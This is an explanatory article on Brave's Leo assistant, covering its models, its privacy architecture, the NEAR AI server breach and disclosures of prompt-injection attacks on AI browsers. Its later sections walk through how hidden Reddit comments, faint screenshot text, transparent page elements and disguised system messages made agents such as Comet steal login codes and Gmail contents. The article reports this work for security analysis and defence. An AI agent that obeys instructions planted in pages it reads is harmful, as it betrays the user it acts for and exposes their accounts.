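# Brave Leo and the security of AI browsers

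## What Brave Leo is and how it has developed

Brave is a free web browser from the company of the same name. It runs on Chromium, the open-source code that Google Chrome also uses, and blocks advertisements and trackers by default. In 2026 the company reported more than 115 million users. Leo is the browser's built-in AI assistant. Users can open it in a panel beside any web page, in a full-page view or from the address bar, and ask it to summarise or translate the page, answer a question about it or write something new. The free version needs no account. Leo works on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS, but only inside Brave.

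Since December 2025, Leo has also had an opt-in mode called AI browsing, in which it opens pages, clicks and types for the user. Most of the debate about the security of Leo and its rivals concerns abilities like these.

### Terms

Leo's answers come from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The "8B" in a name such as Llama 3.1 8B means that the model has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models can generally handle harder questions but cost more to run.

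Leo can answer a question about a web page because the browser sends the page's content, called the page context, to the model along with the question. The model receives both as one run of text, and nothing in its design firmly separates the user's words from those of whoever wrote the page.

An agentic browser has an AI that can follow links, fill in forms and press buttons on websites, as well as answer questions about them. This is risky because the browser holds the user's logged-in sessions. When someone signs in to a bank or an email service, the site typically stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser and then treats requests carrying that cookie as the user's own. Whoever controls the browser can therefore act as the user without knowing the password.

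Browsers have long protected these sessions with the same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading another website's data. A script on a recipe site, for example, cannot read the mailbox in the next tab. But the policy restricts the code of websites, while an AI agent acts as the user does, and users normally read one tab and type into another. An attacker who can steer the agent can therefore get from one site to another without being blocked by the policy.

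Attackers usually steer an agentic browser through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, image or document that the AI follows when the user only asked it to read the content. For example, a user might ask the browser to compare three hotels, and one hotel's page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to first open the guest's email and forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The user wouldn't notice the text, but the model receives it with the rest of the page and may treat it as part of the task. Because the browser is already logged in to the user's email, it could then send the statement. An assistant that can only answer questions might give a worse comparison because of the hidden text, but it couldn't send any email.

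In August 2025, Brave's security staff demonstrated an attack of this type on Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about the problem, quotes their later warning that just summarising a Reddit post could expose someone who is signed in to a bank or email account.

### From one free model to a long menu

Leo began as a much simpler product. Developers and testers could try it from August 2023 in Nightly, Brave's experimental build, and Brave released it on desktop on 2 November 2023 with version 1.60. The free tier ran on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A Premium plan, at $15 a month, added Claude Instant, then Anthropic's faster, lighter model. Brave also promised in its launch post to keep no record of conversations.

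On 25 January 2024 Brave made Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, the default in both the free and paid tiers, citing its rank above Llama 2 and Claude Instant on a public leaderboard. Free users got Mixtral under strict limits and could switch to Llama 2 when they ran out. Brave's co-founder Brian Bondy put the number of users at the time in the "tens of thousands", a tiny share of the browser's audience. Brave replaced Mixtral with Llama 3.1 8B as the free default that autumn and had removed Mixtral entirely by mid-2025, according to the model history in its *Leo’s New Automatic Mode*. Automatic mode, the default since then, picks a model for the user. It shows which model produced the answer, and the user can run the question again on another.

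Meanwhile, Brave extended Leo to more devices and kinds of content. According to its list of announcements, Brave introduced support for PDFs and Google Drive files on 22 February 2024, for Android on 28 February and for iOS on 3 April. Summaries of video calls in Brave Talk, the company's conferencing tool, followed a week later.

Brave's *Bring Your Own Model (BYOM)* records that the feature of that name reached all desktop users on 22 August 2024 with version 1.69. It connects Leo to a model on the user's own computer or to another provider's service. To use a local model, the user installs a program that downloads and runs open models, such as Ollama. The user then downloads a model with one typed command and enters its name in Leo's settings. Clayton, in *Brave New World*, an article for the chip maker Nvidia, writes that local models appeal to people because they can ask about their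 finances or health without sending anything to the cloud.

Running a model locally requires capable hardware. Clayton's figure of up to 149 tokens a second, or about 110 words, comes from Nvidia's own test of a small model with an input of only 100 tokens, while a long web page contains thousands. People can also use "bring your own model" (BYOM) to connect to OpenAI's service, which gives them more choice of model but sends the text to OpenAI.

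On 3 December 2025 Brave added Skills, which are saved prompts that the user runs by typing a slash and a name. "/summarize" is built in, and users can write their own, such as "/vs" to compare any two things. A writer at Android Authority found the feature only after Google announced one with the same name for Chrome, and saw no need to switch, partly because Leo offers models from companies other than Google. The writer acknowledged that Google's version had agentic abilities that Leo's Skills lacked.

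Brave released AI browsing to early testers a week after Skills. Brave leaves it off by default, and the user has to start it manually. In August, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Brave browser is testing WebMCP* that Brave was testing a more direct connection between Leo and websites in Nightly builds.

Leo now offers many models. In Brave's fullest list, published for Android early in 2026, free users get GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, two versions of Llama 4, and a mid-sized Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Premium adds Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large, Pixtral Large, and larger GPT OSS and Qwen models. By October 2026 Leo also had GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model (one anybody can download), with encrypted chat.

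Any list of Leo's models goes out of date quickly. Brave's product page still listed Mixtral long after its removal, so the selector inside Leo is a better guide. The price of Premium has hardly changed. It costs $14.99 a month or $149.99 a year, and one subscription covers up to five devices.

### What Leo does with a page

The browser converts what the user is viewing into a form a model can process. For a web page, it uses the tree of headings, paragraphs and links that browsers build to draw the page. For a YouTube video, Leo uses the transcript, so a chart that nobody describes aloud will probably be missing from the summary. The user can open a PDF in a tab or attach it to the chat with the paperclip button. The user can also type "@" to select several tabs, and Leo draws on all of them in one answer. With a separate opt-in, Leo can sort open tabs by topic and move a group into a new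 window. Brave's software shortens material that exceeds a model's limit, so an answer about a 300-page report may rest on only part of it.

For example, a tenant with a lease open as a PDF might want to know the notice period. The tenant clicks the Leo icon in the sidebar. The first time, Brave asks for consent, and according to Brave's help page, Leo sends no data until the user agrees. The tenant types "How much notice must I give, and which clause sets it?" and presses Enter. The browser sends the servers behind Leo the question, the conversation so far, and as much of the lease as the question requires. Automatic mode selects a model, and its reply appears in the panel beside the lease.

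The tenant can then ask a follow-up question, and the browser sends the earlier exchange with it so that Leo can tell what "that clause" refers to. The browser stores the conversation on the tenant's device unless the tenant has turned history off or chosen a temporary chat. It would be wise for the tenant to read the clause as well, since Brave acknowledges on its product page that Leo makes things up and recommends checking its replies.

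### A reviewer's experience

TechRadar's *Brave Leo AI review*, published in July 2026, gives a fair picture of daily use. Ritoban Mukherjee tested Leo on Windows, macOS and Android and liked how easy it was to start using. Leo was summarising a long policy document from another tab within seconds of the sidebar being opened. Automatic mode chose Claude Sonnet for a delicate writing task and a faster model for a quick factual question. Mukherjee also praised BYOM as rare among browser assistants, and found that a saved Skill was worth the effort of setting it up within days.

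The complaints are mostly about limits. Mukherjee reached the free tier's usage limit during a longer research session and eventually tried Premium as a result. Leo has no team accounts, live support or public API, and Skills are hard to find. Leo can keep some information between sessions, although Mukherjee wrote that it remembers nothing. Users can reopen and continue a saved chat, and on desktop they can enter facts and preferences under a setting called Memories, which Leo then applies to new conversations. Leo does not gradually build a picture of a user from past chats.

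Mukherjee described page awareness as working without uploading anything to a third-party server, which could mislead a reader who cares about privacy. The user uploads nothing by hand, but the page's text leaves the computer unless the model runs locally. The review also reports impressions and gives no accuracy scores, so it is better evidence that Leo is pleasant to use than that its answers are right.

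### Brave's case for AI in the browser, and the users who want none

Brave makes its fullest case for building AI into the browser in its roadmap of 30 June 2025, *Building Browser AI*, by McAlister, who runs the company's premium products. McAlister argues that an assistant in the browser is more convenient than a separate chatbot because it can work with the articles, spreadsheets and PDFs people already have open, so they don't have to copy, paste and explain what they are doing. McAlister also predicts that browsers will "become the natural platform for AI to orchestrate your digital activities", for example with Leo running scheduled searches for concert tickets within a price range.

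The first half of this is persuasive, and Mukherjee's experience with the policy document supports it. The second half requires users to trust the browser much more, because it holds their logged-in sessions as well as their open documents. McAlister recognised this difficulty, and the roadmap criticises browsers that give their AI access to the user's email and bank accounts. It promises separate storage, visible warnings and consent before Leo acts. Brave also has a commercial interest, since it counts AI among the paid features that support the business.

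Many Brave users don't want Leo. Techlore, a privacy education site, says that one of its most popular videos showed people how to strip Brave down to its basics. These users can already turn off or hide Leo at no charge. They can decline the first opt-in, hide the "Ask Leo" suggestion in the appearance settings, or disable Leo completely, although its code stays on the computer.

For people who object even to that, Brave was selling another edition, Brave Origin, by June 2026. It costs $59.99 once and is free on Linux. The separate desktop app leaves out Leo's code, the crypto wallet, the VPN, the news feed and other extras. Brave also offers Origin as an upgrade to the ordinary browser, which switches the same features off but lets the user turn any of them back on.

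The press quickly noticed the awkwardness of Brave charging users to remove features it had added. TweakTown's *Brave launches Origin, a $60 browser that removes the features it added* also accused Brave of adding them without asking. That is fair for the buttons and the code, but less so for Leo's chat, which does nothing until the user opts in. Techlore's *Brave Origin Review* wondered whether the company was "charging you to undo their own choices", but came to support the idea because a browser with paying users has less reason to make money from them in other ways. Its reviewer would still advise most people against the separate app, which also removes useful tools such as private windows that run over the Tor anonymity network. For someone who objects only to Leo, the free switch does nearly everything the $60 option does.

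## Can Leo's privacy promises be checked?

After a user opts in to Leo, the browser sends their questions, and often the page they are reading, to computers they cannot inspect. Brave promises not to keep any of this data. The user's choice of model determines whether anyone outside the company can check that promise.

Brave's post of 15 October 2026, which a Windows forum copied as *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, describes a patient who receives lab results at 11 p.m. and asks the browser's assistant what a flagged number means. The question could go to a model on Amazon's servers, one isolated in special hardware, or one on the patient's own computer.

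### Policy, hardware or one's own machine

The case for relying on Brave's policy is mostly about incentives. Brave sells itself on privacy, so it would lose more than most companies if someone caught it keeping chats, and regulators can punish a firm that breaks its published policy. If Brave keeps nothing, nobody can steal old chats or obtain them through a court. Users also get the widest choice of models this way, including Claude. And many prompts are no more revealing than a web search, as one user argued on the Privacy Guides forum in *How trustworthy is Amazon Bedrock and Brave Leo?*

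Outsiders can't see whether a company keeps its no-logging promise, and there is evidence that some companies don't. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that outsiders then opened the planted links and used the planted credentials. Dragos found signs that providers had been hacked and that marketplace sellers had gained unauthorised access to customers' prompts. These findings are about AI services in general and don't implicate Brave.

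Some people would therefore rather trust hardware, in the form of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed report of which code is running inside. If this works, a dishonest employee can't read the prompts, and outsiders can examine the attestation rather than rely only on a promise. In the forum thread *Erratic Behavior of Leo AI*, someone replying for Brave described most of Leo's models as a matter of "trust brave" but said of the TEE model that "you can verify it yourself".

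Others trust only a model that runs on their own machine, because a company can't log, leak or hand over a prompt it never received. The Privacy Guides user agreed that only local AI is truly private, but couldn't afford the hardware for the models they wanted.

The table shows who could read the patient's question in each case.

| | Ordinary hosted model | GLM 5.3 Flash, encrypted | Local model |
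|---|---|---|---|
| Brave's servers | Handle readable text | Pass on encrypted text | Receive nothing |
| The model's host | Amazon's machines process readable text | NEAR AI's machines decrypt the text only inside the TEE | The user's own computer |
| Who could read the prompt | Brave or Amazon, by breaking their terms, or an intruder on their servers | An intruder running code inside the TEE, or someone able to swap the encryption key | Anyone with access to the user's computer |

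### The ordinary route

The browser sends the question, the page and any text the patient has highlighted to Leo's backend, the servers that Brave runs for the assistant. Leo sometimes also turns the question into queries for Brave Search. The backend passes the request to the model as a proxy, so the model's host doesn't receive the patient's IP address. Encryption protects the text as it travels, but the backend and the model both need it unencrypted.

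From that point on, the patient has to trust what Brave says. Brave says in its privacy policy that it collects no identifiers such as IP addresses, stores no prompts or responses on its servers and trains no models on conversations. The browser encrypts any chat history it saves on the patient's device. Premium subscribers receive tokens that prove somebody has paid without showing who, which Brave says prevents it from connecting a purchase to anyone's chats.

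Under the policy, Brave may also cache large prompts to improve performance, and it deletes them "within minutes". A long lab report could well be large enough to be cached. Brave also collects statistics on the broad category of each query, its language and the model that answered it. It uses two methods, STAR and Nebula, that are meant to reveal totals across many users without revealing what any one person did. For example, Brave might learn what share of people use Leo for creative writing, but not who they are or what they wrote. If the patient sends feedback on a reply, Brave's servers receive some information with it.

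None of this is alarming, but it makes the promise less absolute than "no record" suggests, and the patient can't check whether the cache empties on time.

### Who hosts Claude

For a long time, Brave's promise had a larger exception. Anthropic itself served Leo's Claude models and kept the data for 30 days under its standard terms. Brave could truthfully say that it kept no record of a Claude conversation even though Anthropic still had one.

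Brave ended this arrangement by June 2025. Its help page *What are the differences between Leo's AI Models?* now says that all of Leo's models are hosted "through our own secure infrastructure" and that no data goes to the models' creators. In the forum thread *Leo AI automatic AI model selection*, someone replying for Brave assured a user that prompts to Claude no longer go to Anthropic.

What Brave calls "our own infrastructure" runs on Amazon's machines, with settings that Brave controls. When it announced the change, Brave wrote that Claude and DeepSeek run with zero retention on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. The free open models ran in Brave's own account on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's terms for Bedrock, which Willison quotes in *amazon bedrock data protection*, rule out storing or logging prompts, training Amazon's models on them, or passing them to third parties.

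The user on the Privacy Guides forum felt misled by Brave's talk of hosting its own models, and had found out about Bedrock only by searching obscure GitHub discussions. The complaint has some merit, even though Brave had named Bedrock in a public blog post. Someone who reads only the help page would think they were trusting one company, when they are trusting two. The help page's description is also out of date, because NEAR AI, a separate company, operates the hardware for Leo's encrypted model.

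The move to Bedrock was still an improvement, since it cut the storage of conversations from 30 days to none. But it did this by changing contracts and settings, and users could not verify either the old terms or the new ones.

### The first test of a TEE

Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a model has to compute on readable text, so whoever runs the machine could normally look at it. TEEs are meant to prevent this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* quotes an industry definition of the approach as "the protection of data in use" by computing inside an attested TEE.

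Brave first offered this to Nightly users in November 2025, with the DeepSeek V3.1 model on NEAR AI's hardware. In its announcement, *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency*, Brave said it wanted users to be able to confirm that their chats are private and that the replies come from the model they chose, since a provider can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one.

The check relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash. The TEE's hardware calculates hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone who receives the signed hashes can check the signature, which shows that the chip is genuine, and compare the hashes with those of the published source code. If they match, the machine is running the published code rather than a copy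 altered to save prompts.

In the 2025 test, Brave's own servers verified NEAR AI's report, and the browser then displayed a green label. Privacy Guides' *Brave Announces Verifiable and Transparent TEE Support in Leo* (2025) said the technology let users check for themselves where their requests were running, but Brave had not yet built that. The patient in Brave's example would no longer have had to trust NEAR AI, but would still have had to trust Brave. Brave acknowledged this, called the test "Stage 1" and planned to move the verification closer to users.

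### What changed in October 2026

Since 15 October 2026, Brave has offered encrypted chat in its regular browser as well as its test builds. It works with GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NEAR AI runs its own copy, so using it doesn't involve sending anything to Z.ai. Antipov (2026), in *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the route in detail:

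1. The browser obtains a public key belonging to a TEE at NEAR AI. Anyone can encrypt a message with this key, but only the TEE holds the private key that decrypts it. A check of the TEE's attestation comes first.
2. The browser creates a temporary pair of keys and encrypts the patient's question, together with the earlier conversation that the model needs. It does this afresh for every message.
3. The encrypted text goes to Brave's AI Gateway. The gateway receives the patient's IP address but cannot decrypt the message. It removes the address and forwards the rest to NEAR AI.
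4. The TEE decrypts the message, the model answers it, and the TEE encrypts the answer.
5. The answer returns to the browser, which decrypts it.

The protocol, Oblivious HTTP, separates who is asking from what they ask. Brave's gateway receives the user's IP address but can't read the question, which the TEE reads without receiving the address. The encryption uses well-known standard methods. X25519 lets the two ends agree on a shared secret, HKDF-SHA256 turns the secret into a key, and AES-128-GCM uses the key to encrypt the text and detect tampering.

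On NEAR AI's server, an Intel processor isolates the memory from the server's administrator, and Nvidia graphics chips run the model under similar protection. Data is encrypted between them. GLM 5.3 Flash can still search the web by sending queries to Brave's search service from inside the TEE. According to Brave, this doesn't disclose the conversation, and the queries come from NEAR AI's server rather than the patient's address. A query can still reveal its subject, so Brave might learn that somebody wants to know about high potassium, but not who that person is.

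The main improvement over 2025 is that the patient's browser now encrypts the question. If everything works as described, Brave's servers never hold it in readable form.

### What users still have to take on trust

Brave summarises the result as "even Brave can't read them, and you can verify it". The claim that users can verify it is premature because, according to Antipov, Brave's infrastructure still checks the attestation, not the user's browser. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, describes a stricter design in which the user's program requires signed reports from the processor and the graphics chip before it sends any data.

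This matters because, if a rogue employee or an intruder on Brave's servers could give the patient's browser their own key, the browser would encrypt the question with it. The attacker could then read the question, encrypt it again with the genuine key and send it on without the patient noticing. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Brave plans to have the browser check the attestation itself and to publish a log of the TEEs' keys, which would let people confirm that everyone is receiving the same ones. Until then, the encryption protects users better against accidental logging and ordinary snooping at Brave than against a determined attacker there.

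Users also can't yet rule out the quiet model substitution that Brave warned about in 2025. Brave's October post mentions verifying "the integrity of the model", but Antipov reports that the attestation does not yet prove which weights, or parameters, are in memory. Brave intends to add that proof.

Nearly all the models Leo offers, including Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, still run without this encryption. The encrypted mode is in beta and the user has to select GLM 5.3 Flash to get it, so chats in automatic mode may not have this protection. Belfiore (2026), in *Brave vend son index aux IA*, notes that Brave also sells its search index to developers of other AI assistants, and that Leo's guarantee doesn't cover what people type into those.

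In the forum thread *GLM 5.1 with TEE*, which predates the October release, someone replying for Brave explained why the company couldn't move everything to TEE models. An outside company hosts these models, so expanding them is expensive and Brave can't control outages. The models also lacked some features, such as upgraded search, and could be slower. Brave's long-term goal is to use TEEs for far more of its traffic.

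### The breach at NEAR AI

In the *Erratic Behavior* thread, a user tried to list the only threats that would remain once a browser could check a TEE: Brave and Nvidia might conspire to forge the reports, or Nvidia's hardware might have a flaw. In November 2026, an attacker got in another way, through a bug in the software that runs the model.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that the intruder exploited SGLang, an open-source program that serves AI models, and ran code on one of the company's servers. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as that server processed them, "including requests running in confidential mode". The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users of an older chat product and took data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE.

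NEAR AI acknowledged the cause, writing that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the protected environment. SGLang has to run there because it handles the readable prompts.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reconstructs what happened from the public code. SGLang has a control route for updating a model's weights, and data sent to it can run as code. An administrator is supposed to protect that route with a password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. NEAR AI's proxy, a separate program, should have blocked outsiders from the route, but it had a bug that let a request through. An attacker exploited that bug between 6 and 8 November.

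The attestation would not have revealed any of this in advance. It confirms that a machine is running a particular version of the code, and this machine was running the version NEAR AI had published, which lacked the password. Somebody has to read the code to learn whether it is safe. Miller, who audits such systems as a volunteer, shows how hard that is. A company called teemoon had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July. It noted in August that the control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy stood in front of them, but it missed both the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy.

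Miller found only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of a shared component, and knew of no provider whose bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws, covered it. Miller also describes a weakness at another service, Venice, that four volunteer reviews had missed, including one of Miller's own. The key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so someone controlling Venice's servers could replace it and read the reply. Leo's encrypted chat should avoid this particular problem because Oblivious HTTP derives the key for the answer from the encrypted exchange itself.

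Nobody has shown that the intruder saw any Leo chats. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) reported on 10 November that NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled them. Brave does not appear to have commented publicly. The configuration file that Miller's article links to as lacking a password is for GLM 5.3 Flash, the model behind Leo's encrypted chat. This suggests that the setup for Leo's model had the same gap, but the file doesn't show which model the breached server was running.

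If the intruder did see Leo prompts, Oblivious HTTP would have limited the damage, because the prompts would have arrived without users' IP addresses. But the patient could still be identified if the lab report had their name at the top. Oblivious HTTP would also make it hard for NEAR AI to warn the people affected, since it wouldn't know who they were. Brave could at least publish a general notice, which should include what it knows.

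The breach alone doesn't make the ordinary route the better choice. A similar bug on a conventional server would expose prompts too, and outsiders would probably learn only what the company chose to tell them. Because NEAR AI publishes its code and configuration, Miller could trace the failure to a missing password. But choosing GLM 5.3 Flash means relying on new software that few professionals have examined. It gives good protection against curious staff at Brave or NEAR AI, but much less against a skilled hacker.

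A TEE also protects nothing if the provider bypasses it. Miller discusses Phala, which sells only TEE-based AI. Phala appears to have been one of three providers that the marketplace OpenRouter disconnected after planted secrets exposed a breach or misuse. Its breached server had been running in a developer mode that skipped the protection.

### Keeping the question at home

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is sceptical of using TEEs for AI features in messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), Portnoy and Klosowski note that users of these apps expect only the participants to be able to read a conversation, which end-to-end encryption helps to guarantee mathematically. An AI feature that sends messages to a company's server for processing makes this less certain, even if the server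 has a TEE. Portnoy and Klosowski find AI that runs entirely on the device "less concerning".

Their argument doesn't transfer directly to Leo, because someone who asks Leo a question intends the model to receive it, whereas someone who messages a friend doesn't expect a server to read the message. But the argument does apply when a user opens a private conversation in a browser tab and asks Leo to summarise it, since the other people in the conversation never agreed to that. "End-to-end encrypted" can also mislead as a description of Leo. In a messaging app the ends are usually the participants' own devices, but with Leo one end is a server at NEAR AI, and its secrecy depends on chips and software as well as mathematics.

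With a local model, connected through BYOM, the patient's question isn't sent to a remote server. The patient still has to trust Brave's browser, which handles the text, and malicious software on the computer could read the question. But the patient doesn't need a retention policy or attestation, because no outside company runs the model. If the patient connects Leo to a remote service instead, this protection is lost and that service's terms apply.

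For a question about lab results, a local model is the most private choice if the patient's computer can run one well enough to give a useful answer. Otherwise, GLM 5.3 Flash has an advantage over the ordinary route if the patient removes their name first. But running the model locally does not protect against instructions hidden in the page it reads. Brave warned in June 2026 that such attacks work on local models as well as cloud models.

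## What Brave found when it tested other AI browsers

In mid-2025, while Brave was building an agent mode for Leo, its security staff examined how other companies had built theirs. They found that attackers could use planted text to take over three AI browsers: Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, and Opera Neon, which Opera was then testing with a limited number of users. Artem Chaikin, a mobile security engineer at Brave, did the research and wrote it up with Shivan Kaul Sahib, the company's vice president of privacy and security. They disclosed four attacks in 2025.

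| Browser | What the user asked for | Where the planted text was | Reported | Brave's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | A summary of a page | A Reddit comment | 25 July | 20 August |
| Comet | An answer about a screenshot | Faint text in an image | 1 October | 21 October |
| Fellou | To go to a website | Visible text on the site | 20 August | 21 October |
| Opera Neon | A summary of a page | A transparent page element | 14 October | 31 October |

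### From a summary to a stolen account

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a user who opens a Reddit post on which an attacker has left a comment. A spoiler tag covers the comment's text, so the user sees nothing odd. The user clicks Comet's button for summarising the page and does nothing else. The attack then runs by itself:

1. Comet sends part of the page, including the comment, to its model without separating the user's request from the page's text.
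2. The model follows the comment as if the user had written it. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
3. The agent starts a new login to Perplexity with that address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
4. The agent opens Gmail, where the user has a logged-in session, and reads the code.
5. The agent posts the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

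The attacker reads the reply and can then sign in to the user's Perplexity account without a password or access to the user's computer. The attacker doesn't need a website either, since anyone can comment on Reddit.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix. Brave retested the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, and Brave published a post about it a week later. Further testing showed that Perplexity hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave added a note to the post and reported the problem again.

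### Why the same-origin policy did not help

The same-origin policy compares the scheme, host name and port in two pages' addresses. For Gmail these are "https", "mail.google.com" and 443. Reddit has a different host name, so the browser would have stopped a script on Reddit from reading the login code.

Comet's agent opened Gmail and typed the reply on Reddit as the user would, without needing a script. The policy doesn't restrict either step.

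Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the agent automatically carries information between sites, because whatever it reads on one page stays in its history when it moves to the next. They tested this on imitation websites. The agent first handled private information on a page such as a bank account or an inbox. It then did a harmless task on a second site, where the researchers had planted instructions to reveal that information.

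When the second site was a form the attacker controlled, Comet wrote the private data into it in 87 of 90 runs across the three models tested. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, did so in 29 of 30. On imitation Reddit pages, Comet leaked the data in 18 of 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20 of 30 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran each pairing of sites only three times per model, so the result for any one pairing means little, but the totals are too high to put down to chance. Their test was also easier for the attacker than Brave's, because the agent had already read the private data. Still, they published these results in June 2026, ten months after Brave's first post.

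### Screenshots and Fellou

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that text too faint for a person to notice could still reach the model as instructions. They suspected that Comet used text-recognition software on the image, but couldn't confirm this because Comet isn't open source. A filter that checks only the text in a page's code would miss words that appear only in an image.

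Fellou resisted hidden text better, but it treated visible text as trusted. When a user asked its assistant to go to a website, even without asking for a summary, the browser sent the site's contents to the model along with the request, and the site's text could override what the user wanted. A careful user might notice the planted text when the page opened, but the model would already have received it.

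Brave's timeline for these two flaws lists no reply or fix from either company. Brave gave Fellou two months before publishing. It gave Perplexity less than three weeks, which is short for a flaw that the company may not have fixed.

### Opera Neon and Opera's reply

*Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack in which Chaikin hid instructions in a fully transparent part of a web page. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant opened the user's Opera account page, copied the email address and sent it to the attacker's server. As in the Comet attack, the assistant carried private data from one site to another, but the damage was smaller because nobody can log in with an email address alone.

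Opera replied in detail on 23 October. It rated the flaw low-risk and said it had dealt with it on the same day, counting from when its staff noticed the report. They noticed it at about 11:30 UTC on 20 October, and the fix was in production by 22:17, but Brave had filed the report six days earlier. Opera says its system rejected the report for lacking written steps to reproduce the attack, so its staff missed it until a routine check. They then asked Brave to delay publication, and Brave agreed. Brave confirmed that the fix worked and, according to its *Security & Privacy in Agentic Browsing* (2025), published its own account on 31 October.

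Opera based the low rating partly on protections that Neon already had, such as blocking the agent from banking sites and other high-risk pages. That block weakens Brave's warning that the same attack could have taken card details from a user's bank, though it evidently didn't cover Opera's own account page.

Opera also reproduced the attack only 10% of the time, because a model doesn't respond in the same way on every run. Suppose that users of the unpatched browser ask for a summary of the malicious page 1,000 times. If each request independently has a 10% chance of triggering the attack, about 100 will trigger it. A user who makes ten such requests has a 65% chance of triggering the attack at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

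The 10% figure is uncertain because Opera didn't publish how many times it tried the attack. If the attack worked once in ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, or from about 3 to 445 of the 1,000 requests. Ten successes in 100 attempts would narrow that range to between about 49 and 176 requests.

Opera's better argument is that few people would have been exposed. An attacker had to lure someone to a particular page, and that person had to give the assistant the right command. If one visitor in 100 did so, the attacker would need 100,000 Neon users to visit the page to expose 1,000 of them, and only early testers had Neon. So "low-risk" reasonably described the danger to Opera's users as a whole, but not to someone already on the page. The argument is much weaker for the first Comet attack, where the planted text was on Reddit, a site people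 visit anyway.

### Brave's commercial interest

Brave competes with all three companies and had its own product to promote. Its first post about Comet begins by announcing that Leo will soon be able to book flights, with Brave's privacy guarantees intact. Its post about Opera Neon calls the risk "terrifying" and then praises Brave's privacy features. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib credits Brave's work with shaping the debate in 2025 and says that OpenAI adopted several of the company's recommendations in Atlas.

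Brave also chose which browsers to test and which results to publish. It looked at Nanobrowser, another AI browsing tool, at about the same time as Comet, but none of the four disclosures covers Nanobrowser, so readers can't tell whether it did better. Brave also didn't publish the results of the same attacks on Leo. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* pointed out that Leo faces similar security problems.

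Later evidence supports The Decoder's point. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues planted fake reviews on a web page, and Brave's own assistant picked the attacker's listing in every trial. However, they were testing manipulated recommendations rather than data theft.

Brave's interest is a good reason to be careful about its choice of targets and its more dramatic wording. In the second post, for instance, Brave warns that summarising a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money, which none of the four demonstrations showed. Brave's interest is a weaker reason to doubt the flaws, because Opera reproduced the attack on Neon and Perplexity tried to patch the first flaw in Comet. Brave has also reported flaws to companies outside this group. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), it told Mozilla in May 2026 about a similar flaw in Mozilla's Tabstack agent, which Mozilla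 confirmed the next day and later fixed.

### The audit that Perplexity paid for

The best answer to doubts about Brave's motives is an audit that Perplexity itself commissioned before launching Comet. The security firm Trail of Bits attacked the browser's AI assistant in April 2025, three months before Brave's first report, but the results came out only in February 2026.

The auditors first mapped how data could move between the user's computer, which holds the cookies and browsing history, and Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and the agent. The assistant could fetch web pages, control the browser and search the user's history, and an attacker might use any of these tools to extract data.

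Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes four prompt injection techniques that worked. The auditors disguised their instructions as directions for summarising the page, a security check, a system message or a user request. They combined these techniques into five attacks. In each one, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

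One of the attacks worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected them, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. A company testing only the corrected version would have concluded that its browser was safe against that attack, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that an agent is secure.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the auditors had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity may well have stopped those attacks, but the underlying weakness remained. In July, Brave again got Comet to read a user's Gmail after a request for a summary. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, cites a separate test in which researchers got Comet to send private data to an outside server without triggering Perplexity's checks. The data within reach included Gmail messages and calendar invitations.

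Perplexity deserves credit for commissioning the audit and allowing such embarrassing results to come out, but Comet's users would have benefited from having them sooner. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents released in the same month as the audit results, lists no documented outside testing of Comet, although Trail of Bits had done its work ten months earlier.

### How often real attackers do this

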